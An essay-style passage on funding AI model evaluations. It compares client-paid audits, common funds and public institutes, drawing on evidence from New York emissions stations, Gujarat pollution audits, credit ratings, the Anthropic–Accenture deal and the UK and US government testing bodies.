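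Areas with many stations might have had higher pass rates for innocent reasons, or because nearby mechanics shared tricks. The researchers therefore looked at 442 stations that seemed to test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a utility. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer just before the test, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check each system. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made the trick harder. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point but had almost no effect for the newer ones, so competition appeared to matter mainly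 where cheating was easier.

The owners' willingness to leave mattered too. Competition did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. New stations, most of which closed within two years, reacted to nearby rivals several times as strongly as established stations did. New stations without rivals were stricter than average, so pressure to win customers seems to explain this reaction better than lower standards of honesty.

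The researchers inferred lenience from patterns in the results, so their findings don't show that any particular mechanic cheated. Competition also explains only part of the problem, since a station with no rival nearby may still want to please its regular customers. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

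The fixed price is the detail of the setting most relevant to AI evaluation. A minimum fee would stop careless evaluators from undercutting careful ones, but they could still compete by being lenient. The comparison between stations suggests that making it harder for the client to leave would help more, for example through the fixed terms that Moore and colleagues proposed for financial auditors.

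### Whether accreditation is enough

Firms that sell audits tend to favour rules about who may do the work. Desai's firm would gain from such rules, but her proposals address real weaknesses. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. She also wants reports to state what the assessor examined and what it left out. She warns about firms assessing controls they helped to design. Bans on selling advice to audit clients are meant to prevent a related conflict.

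Desai points to a joint offering by AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and AIUC, which has its own certification for AI agents. The offering combines SOC 2 examinations, a common way to report on a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of the agents. A fixed list of tests makes it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward subject, and retesting every quarter reduces the risk that an outdated result misleads people. These tests would help most with known problems, because someone has to understand a danger before writing a standard test for it.

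Like a licence, accreditation leaves the developer free to choose the most lenient firm that qualifies. Every emissions station in New York needed a licence and had to follow a prescribed procedure. In 2010 the state audited every station at least once, carrying out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in total, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Pass rates still rose with competition. These controls may have prevented much cheating, but they did not remove the reward for lenience.

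An AI auditor would have more discretion than a mechanic who plugs a cable into a car, because the auditor decides how many times to try to break a safeguard and whether an odd result deserves another week of work. Two accredited auditors could therefore follow the same standard and reach different conclusions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is an overstatement, since government institutes also test models, but it fits most of the commercial audits that developers are now promising. The paper calls for a body that would handle funding and independence as well as accreditation.

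### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

The largest client-paid arrangement in AI evaluation so far is between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. It is described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), assess whether they behave as intended and check their safeguards. As embedded evaluators, they should be able to observe models during training and speak directly to Anthropic's staff.

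Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, so the figure is not the price of an audit. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the sums as commitments, while Anthropic says the companies "expect to invest" them. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, which suggests that investors thought the business would be valuable.

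Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report what they find. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, but will pay for the work directly because neither source exists yet. Anthropic therefore presents direct payment as a temporary measure, but such an arrangement can last, particularly once both sides have built teams and budgets around it.

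Accenture and Anthropic also do business together beyond the evaluation. In December 2025 they set up a joint group to train around 30,000 Accenture staff and help corporate clients use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "our largest ever deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Anthropic also announced joint products for banks, hospitals, life science companies and public bodies. The two companies have since launched a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, which Accenture advertises alongside its services for installing Claude.

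Accenture therefore buys from Anthropic, sells services built on its models and evaluates those models. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, publishing it could make Accenture's clients hesitate over projects that other parts of the firm were selling them. The repair shops in New York were in a similar position. They earned a small fee for the test and much more from other business that depended on staying on good terms with the customer.

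Accenture's size reduces the concern, as does its business with many other clients and with Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000-employee training program* reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI eight days earlier. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business, although the managers of the evaluation team, like an audit partner with one large account, might not.

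Accenture is large enough that it could plausibly pass the financial part of Anthropic's test of independence. The part about operational dependence is harder to judge because tens of thousands of Accenture's developers use Claude Code. Someone applying the test would have to decide how easily those developers could switch to another company's tool, and whether a team within Accenture can be independent of the firm's wider interests.

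If Accenture spends the planned $1 billion on evaluation, it would have a lot to lose by becoming known for hiding faults. But it would also have to earn the money back, which means keeping Anthropic satisfied until other developers hire it. The investment becomes a better guarantee of honesty as more developers pay for its evaluations.

METR's presence at Anthropic should also help. It has a different source of funding, and Anthropic says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. If the two evaluators examine some of the same questions, METR may report a fault that Accenture left out. Anthropic could strengthen this check by asking both teams to investigate a few of the same questions before they see each other's work.

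### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of client-paid audits argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which compares issuer-paid with investor-paid credit ratings, summarizes the argument for rating agencies: no single fee could be worth risking the investor confidence on which their business heavily depends. In the theoretical model in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, reputation similarly ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments.

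In the earlier calculation, hiding a fault protects 40% of the value of one client, and the evaluator loses all its clients if the fault is discovered. Under those assumptions, the argument's strength depends on how many clients the evaluator has and how long the fault takes to surface. The last column below assumes that the fault is discovered after five years and that the evaluator treats $1.20 lost a year from now as equal to $1 lost today.

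| Number of equal clients | Chance of discovery needed if the fault surfaces at once | Chance needed if it surfaces after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 8% | 20% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 2% |

An evaluator with 50 clients is better off reporting a fault honestly, even if the risk of exposure is small and distant. If it has only one client and exposure would come much later, it gains by hiding the fault unless discovery is almost certain.

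AI evaluation is closer to the top of the table. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and the White House Accord has six corporate signatories. An evaluator that specializes in frontier models might have two or three large clients, each accounting for much of its income. A general audit firm has many more clients in other industries, so it has more to lose from a scandal, but it also has more services to sell to the developer.

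Reputation gives readers some reason to trust an evaluator's findings about faults that surface quickly. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot's safeguards are strong and the public breaks them in the first week, everyone can see the mistake. But a rare dangerous behaviour may not appear for years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Poor security or careless internal use of a model may never become public. Even when a fault does emerge, outsiders may mistake a cover-up for an honest error.

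The calculation also assumes that clients abandon an evaluator once they learn that it hid a fault. Clients who want lenience might choose it for that reason. A New York station known for passing dirty cars would attract drivers until the state closed it. Reputation protects the public only when the people who read the reports can punish a bad evaluator. Insurers, corporate customers or regulators could, for instance, refuse to accept its work, so that developers have to go elsewhere.

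Laws that require an audit can weaken that pressure. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted ratings more than who pays for them. If a rule accepts a rating from any approved agency, the issuer needs a rating to satisfy the rule and has less reason to care whether investors believe it. Similarly, when Illinois starts requiring yearly audits in 2028, a developer could comply with a report that few experts respect, as long as the auditor qualifies under the act.

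The bond market offers a partial test of the reputation argument, because S&P and Moody's had many clients and well-known names, and defaults eventually showed which ratings had been wrong. S&P's ratings still rose after it began to charge issuers, and they rose where fees or the issuer's incentives were greater. Reputation may have kept the increase small, and it may have had a considerable effect if the ratings also became better at predicting default, but it did not remove the influence of who was paying.

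Concern for a firm's reputation also has to influence the people who do the work. After the 2007 financial crisis, Moody's employees testified to Congress that the company's culture had changed when it sold shares to the public. They said the company pushed staff to focus on revenue and market share rather than its reputation. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may be in another job by the time a bad rating is discovered.

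More competition among evaluators would probably not help while developers choose their own evaluators. Bennett and colleagues cite research finding that bond ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. The reputation argument assumes that each evaluator has many clients. If many new evaluators compete for six developers, each evaluator has fewer clients and each developer has more evaluators to shop among. The Accord and the Illinois law are likely to attract new evaluators, and in New York competition increased leniency most at new stations.

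## Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund

Under a common fund, the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator, but such funds have only been proposed for AI. The best evidence on whether they would improve audits comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to be audited yearly. For most of these audits, a private firm visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. It then reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Until the reform, plants hired and paid these firms themselves. As safeguards, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required their teams to renew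 their certification every two years, and allowed the board to strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and that some reports sold for as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The board trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

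In 2009 and 2010 the researchers and the board tested a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half the plants, chosen at random, entered the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
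- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, or backchecks, typically about ten days after the auditor had been there.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

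The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of these plants so they could compare both groups' reports with independent measurements.

### How the reports and the pollution changed

At the plants that hired their own auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance with the pollution limits. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, while the backchecks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. An auditor can invent a figure just under the limit at no cost, and it lets the plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

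Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of their readings for airborne particles were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the backcheck readings.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came from better auditors volunteering for the new system. It is also unlikely that auditors improved simply because the higher fees gave them more resources, since they could have used those resources at all their plants.

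A stricter comparison of the same firms, which subtracts the backcheck reading from the auditor's, points in the same direction but is less certain. If the new system had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research centre, J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. A few plants outside the new system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of all readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers believe those high readings were genuine.

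The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, which probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when they found readings up to one and a half times the limit.

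### Which part did the work

Every plant in the new system received all the parts together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a flat fee doesn't stop them from choosing a lenient one, and backchecks do little to reduce the value of a reputation for leniency. If the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor can't afford to take the measurements. Without backchecks, an auditor can keep a generous fee and skip the work, or accept a secret payment from the plant.

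Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. The other plants showed no such jump, which suggests that the bonus contributed to the increase. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all the auditors in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could also have contributed.

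Tentative evidence suggests that backchecks also improved reporting by themselves. After the researchers began checking plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client checked reported more accurately at the plants that paid them directly.

In the earlier calculation, random assignment reduces L, the profit an auditor loses by delivering an unfavorable report, because the plant can't dismiss the auditor. Backchecks raise q, the chance of discovery. The penalty P was probably modest, because a place in the new system wasn't especially lucrative. Honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. It is therefore less likely that auditors became honest mainly to protect a valuable job.

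### What Gujarat did next

The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which took three years, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes, had supported the experiment. It dates the new guidelines to 23 January 2015. That March the board introduced software that assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed price.

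J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. By 2019, however, officials were only reading the reports, and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

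Gujarat was therefore running a version the experiment had never tested. Its auditors had less reason to please the plants, but they could still skip measurements or take bribes with little risk of being caught. Random assignment and a fixed fee alone are unlikely to cut false reports by 80%.

The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but did not adopt them. In both states, plants only had to certify their own compliance, no court had ordered outside audits, and there was no existing group of auditors to assign.

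### How far the evidence applies to AI

Before the experiment, Gujarat already certified auditors, limited their terms and threatened to strike them off, but they still filed false reports. The new US state laws on IVOs rely heavily on similar qualifications. The experiment is good evidence that changing who assigns, pays and checks the auditors can achieve more than certifying them, since the same certified firms reported differently under the two systems.

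The accuracy bonus is harder to copy, because it needs a measurement that someone else can repeat. In Gujarat, the second team could take the same reading at the same pipe. Two evaluators who run a fixed set of questions on the same version of a model with the same settings should also get similar scores, so a fund could pay a bonus for accuracy on such tests. But an evaluator may also have to judge whether a safeguard would stop a determined expert, or whether a developer's safety argument is convincing. Two competent teams can disagree about that, and a bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will say.

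The auditors in Gujarat also worked from a fixed list of pollutants. They could invent a reading, but they had little choice about whether to look for unfamiliar dangers, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether a common fund would lead auditors to examine hard questions.

The experiment also did not test how to collect the money, because the researchers had raised the central pool themselves. It lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the effect could weaken over a longer period if auditors and backcheckers began to collude.

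### Collecting the money

Proposals for AI funds differ on whether developers should have to contribute. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest a voluntary AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

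The Federation of American Scientists paper proposes a federal clearinghouse financed by a voluntary fee from developers. Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring developers to pay in advance, much as US public companies fund the regulator that oversees their auditors. This fee would depend on the expected work, including how many model families a developer has and how much they change, with a sliding scale for different companies. A public body would approve the budget, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

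If contributions are voluntary, a developer can threaten to leave the fund. Suppose six developers each pay in $20 million a year, and one leaves after a bad report. (These figures, and those used below to test the proposals, are illustrative.) If the fund cut everyone's work equally, an evaluator that earns $6 million a year from it would lose about $1 million, much less than if the developer were its only client. But the fund's managers, who choose the evaluators, would lose $20 million a year, and they might start to favour evaluators that rarely upset contributors.

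Long funding commitments would weaken the threat. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board's work over six years. Meta can't take that money back after an unwelcome decision, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

Even with long commitments, a developer with poor safety practices could refuse to join a voluntary fund and hire its own auditor. Only legislation could prevent that, and current proposals in Congress would not. Under the draft Great American AI Act, large developers would hire licensed IVOs themselves, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Pooled funding has some support within the industry. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*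 that Anthropic's policy framework calls for it, along with safeguards against developers shopping for evaluators.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as a different remedy for the same conflict of interest. An insurer that underestimates a model's dangers has to pay claims from its own capital, so it has a reason to want an honest assessment. Koivula and Tlaie also expect insurance to help eventually, but they warn that AI risks may be global and much harder to insure than car accidents. An insurer also can't lose more than its capital, so it has little financial reason to investigate the risk of a disaster that would cost several times that amount.

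### Choosing the evaluator

Koivula and Tlaie would have the fund choose among evaluators with a record of testing models and good security, and rotate them after a set period. The Federation of American Scientists proposal has the clearinghouse assign accredited auditors. Kalkar and colleagues set out the process in more detail:

1. A separate oversight body decides which IVOs are qualified for which kinds of work.
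2. Qualified IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan of what they would do and what it would cost.
3. A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest checks each plan's technical quality, staffing and security. It compares prices only among the plans that pass.
4. If several IVOs are suitable, the committee chooses by rotation or competition, without favouring those that already have work.
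5. The developer can object if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't choose the replacement.

This process addresses a weakness of pure random assignment, which can give a job to evaluators who lack the expertise for it. The auditors in Gujarat all did much the same job, but a team that is excellent at testing for hacking ability may know nothing about viruses. However, relying on the committee's judgement creates a new opportunity for influence. Its members may favour evaluators they know, and evaluators will learn which plans tend to win. A fund could limit this by having the committee decide only which evaluators are competent for the job, then drawing lots among them.

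A more serious objection is that there may be too few competent evaluators to draw from. In Gujarat more auditors volunteered than the new system could use, but for some AI risks there might be only three qualified teams. Random assignment would still be useful. In the earlier example of shopping for a favourable report, such a report would raise the reader's estimate that the model is safe to 67% if the developer could privately consult three evaluators, and to 82% if a fund picked one of the three at random.

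With so few evaluators, however, the fund would find it hard to drop a careless one, and conflicts of interest would reduce the choice further. A strict rule would probably keep Accenture from evaluating Anthropic's models because the two companies do other business together. If a subject has only one qualified evaluator, the fund has no real choice about whom to assign, and it should tell readers so.

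A fund might help increase the supply of auditors. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that the market for independent AI assurance has not yet developed at scale, partly because demand is weak and investors are hesitant. Compulsory contributions would create steady demand, and Kalkar and colleagues would spend some of the money on training, shared methods and new evaluators. Experienced teams would still take time to build, so a fund that began with many assignments could accept weak evaluators to fill them.

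Assignments also need to last long enough for an evaluator to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where that takes considerable effort. If it takes 300 hours at $150 an hour, it costs $45,000, or $9,000 a year when spread over a five-year assignment. The developer must not be able to end the longer assignment early, and even then friendships with the developer's staff could affect the evaluator's judgement.

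### Paying for the work

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the fund pay at milestones such as the completion of data collection, the delivery of evidence that others can inspect, and the final assessment. The work would count as complete if certified evaluators did it and followed the agreed plan, documenting and justifying any changes. The fund administrator wouldn't see the findings, because knowing them might affect its impartiality.

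The plan bars extra pay for favourable results or for finding more failures. An evaluator with a $600,000 assignment would receive that amount whether it found no faults or thirty. This removes the direct financial reward for both underreporting and overreporting. The plan would still allow an accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat, which depended on whether a second measurement agreed with the first, not on whether the plant passed.

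Milestone payments, like a flat fee, reward evaluators for finishing cheaply, and may discourage them from following up a surprise. Suppose a tester notices strange behaviour that would take another 100 hours and $15,000 to investigate. Kalkar and colleagues would let the evaluator change its plan, but the evaluator also needs a way to be paid for the extra hours. Their proposal includes a protected reserve for retesting, and a fund could add a small allowance to each contract for unplanned work.

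Pooling the money also leaves the developer in control of access to its models and staff, so an evaluator paid from the fund may still fear receiving less information next time. Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitrator resolve disputes over access and would let an IVO report that it had too little evidence, so that a developer couldn't get a passing result by withholding information. Koivula and Tlaie add penalties for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference.

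### Cost and delay

The new system in Gujarat nearly doubled the average audit fee, and the backchecks cost extra. Duflo and colleagues estimate the total cost at $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The benefits depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters. If nobody acts on an AI evaluator's findings, a more accurate report may not be worth its higher price.

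The sums proposed for AI are small compared with what one developer already plans to spend. Anthropic's planned investment in its work with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. The highest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, $50 million, is at most a quarter of that. A developer could pay into the fund and still spend far more on an evaluator it chose itself, whose longer and more detailed reports might attract most of the attention.

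Delay could be a greater obstacle. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If the fund needed six weeks to collect bids, check for conflicts and hear objections, the evaluator would have about two weeks before the next release. The fund can avoid most of this delay by assigning evaluators before it knows which models they will test. The researchers in Gujarat similarly allocated auditors at the start of each year. An evaluator with a multi-year assignment could start on a new model as soon as the developer had a version to share.

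## Paying from public budgets

When a government pays for AI testing out of taxes, the developer can't withhold a fee or cancel a contract. The testers are usually salaried officials, so their pay doesn't depend on what they find. But ministers, or the officials around them, decide how much money the work gets, what the testers examine and often what they publish. The government evaluators in Britain and the United States both had trouble in 2026, for different reasons.

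### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and possible misuse. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

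*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the institute's own. That implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year for the British institute, less than half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in its work with Accenture. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). How much this adds to the yearly budget depends on how quickly the institute spends it.

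The government could also take money away fairly easily. DSIT agrees its funding with the Treasury and Parliament, but Parliament votes on a few large totals. DSIT (2026) breaks these down in a memorandum on its 2026–27 spending into areas such as research councils and broadband, without a separate line for the institute. It also warns that allocations may change during the year and that ministers decide how to use any money left over. The department's settlement for day-to-day spending runs to 2028–29, but it doesn't protect the institute's share of the total. A minister who disliked the institute's findings could probably cut its funding without asking Parliament to vote on the cut.

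DSIT describes the Government Office for Science and a council that advises on regulation as functionally independent, but not the institute. In September 2026 Jade Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Holding both posts should help her get test results to ministers quickly, but it could make it awkward for the institute to publish a finding that reflects badly on a policy she advised on.

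The department has commercial interests as well. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI and plans to spend some of it on shares in AI start-ups. If the institute reported a serious fault in one of those companies' models, the government's investment could lose value. The government also expects up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at a new biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but ministers who want those credits have some reason to stay on good terms with both developers.

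The institute has still published unwelcome conclusions about the industry. In November 2026 it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This conclusion supported the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was calling for an international agreement on AI at the time. A harder test would be whether the institute would publish a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious fault in a model that a ministry had just started using to decide benefit claims.

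### The US centre and the White House

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired them within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also served as acting director since then. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

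In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, two former government officials said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there.

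Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The informal arrangement adds to the problem because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. If the Commerce Department formally ordered the centre to delay a report, Congress could ask to see the order, but a remark in a White House meeting would be much harder to trace.

Others see an advantage in the move, because officials who are closer to the president may gain influence and a larger budget. The centre needs the money. OpenAI, whose models it might test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. The company may simply want competent government testing, which would reassure its customers. Still, staff at a small agency that needs allies in Congress will notice which companies support it, and may hesitate to criticize them.

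An evaluator that reports to the White House could overstate dangers as well as understate them. Officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to make a danger sound worse than the tests suggest, and a president who wants to restrict a rival country's models may welcome alarming results about them. Readers can check for bias by comparing the tests and wording a government evaluator uses for domestic and foreign developers.

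### When access depends on goodwill

The British institute can't compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only new legislation could change this. To test models before release, the institute therefore depends on the goodwill of the developers and, as it learned in September 2026, of the American government.

That month the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as one of two times in a month that the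 company declined to submit a model.

The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is more than a quarter of the usual two months between a developer's releases, so a developer that keeps to its schedule may release the model before the tests can influence any decision about it.

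The request covered two developers at once, and the stated reason was American security, so it does not look like a punishment for a bad report. It also shows that the institute's budget does little to protect its access to models. Throughout those 17 days, the institute had its salaries, computers and tests, but could not examine the models it most wanted to see.

A public institute has no fees to lose, but it could still lose funding if a developer cut off its access to models. Suppose an institute spends $80 million a year testing models from six developers, and one of them stops cooperating after a critical report. (This example and those that follow are hypothetical.) The institute keeps its $80 million until the next budget, but it can no longer advise ministers on that developer. The Treasury may then ask why it should pay the full amount for less information. If it cut funding in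 proportion, the institute would lose about $13 million a year.

A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, so a developer could avoid testing only by giving up British customers. The law would be less useful if the United States forbade the developer to share the model. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An American developer under such an order would have to obey it, so a British institute also needs an agreement with the US government.

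### Low pay and the next employer

Public evaluators compete for staff with the companies they examine. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute has recruited leading technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. People may accept a lower salary because they care about the work or want early access to new models, but developers can also offer interesting work.

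Hiring replacements does not immediately restore what an institute loses when staff leave. Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff, a quarter of them leave each year, and each replacement needs six months to become fully useful. The institute loses the equivalent of 12.5 full-time staff, or one-eighth of its technical capacity. The people who leave may also have been the only ones who knew why a particular test gave odd results on an earlier model.

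The prospect of a job at a developer can influence government testers before they leave. Suppose a tester has a 20% chance of later joining a developer for four years at $200,000 a year more than the government pays. That prospect is worth $160,000 on average. If writing a harsh report would halve that chance, the tester would lose an average of $80,000 by writing it, even though the institute's funding would be unaffected.

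Testers may also benefit from being tough, because finding a fault that everyone else missed shows skill. A developer with a serious security team might prefer to hire a tester who had exposed its faults. The risk of leniency is probably greatest where a report depends on judgement, such as whether a safety argument is convincing, because a lenient conclusion there doesn't make the tester look incompetent.

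For a year after testers leave, a government could bar them from joining a developer they have examined. This would weaken the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer, but it would also discourage people from taking the job, especially at a lower salary. Paying staff during the waiting period would help. At $200,000 per person, 25 departures a year would cost up to $5 million, or about 6% of an $80 million budget.

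### Public bodies that charge the companies they oversee

A government can also pay its evaluators with fees from the industry, as the United States does for drug reviews and bank supervision. The evaluators remain public officials and taxpayers save money, but the evaluators may face some of the same incentives as auditors paid by their clients.

In the United States, a company that applies for approval of a new drug generally pays a fee to the Food and Drug Administration. The company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, so approval earns the agency nothing extra. In return for the fees, the agency commits to targets for how quickly it will decide, which it negotiates with the industry. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years.

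The pressure therefore comes mainly from the deadline. A reviewer with an unresolved safety question a week before the target date can approve the drug, turn it down or miss the target. Everyone can see a missed target at once, whereas harm from a drug approved too soon may take years to emerge. An agency that misses many targets may also have a harder time when Congress next considers the fees. The same pressure could arise in AI if developers paid a government institute in return for a promise to finish every test within two weeks. An evaluator that runs out of time should be able to report that a question remains open and still keep the fee.

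Bank supervision has a different weakness, which is that banks can change supervisors. Many American banks operate under a state charter, and state and federal supervisors often take turns examining them. State supervisors typically collect fees from the banks they charter, and a bank can leave by switching to a national charter. This makes the bank somewhat like a client that can change auditors, even though both supervisors are public bodies.

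Suppose a bank pays its state supervisor $200,000 a year and would normally stay with it for at least five more years. If a harsh rating raises the chance that the bank immediately switches to another supervisor by ten percentage points, giving that rating loses the supervisor at least $100,000 in expected fees. The supervisor would not face this loss if the bank had to pay its fee into a central budget whichever supervisor it chose.

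Alternating supervisors also gives outsiders a way to detect leniency. If one supervisor consistently rates the same banks higher than the other does, differences between the banks can't explain the gap. A government could also have two evaluators with different funding examine the same developer in alternate years. But AI models change much faster than most banks, so both evaluators would need to run some of the same tests on the same version of a model.

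### Which tests governments should run

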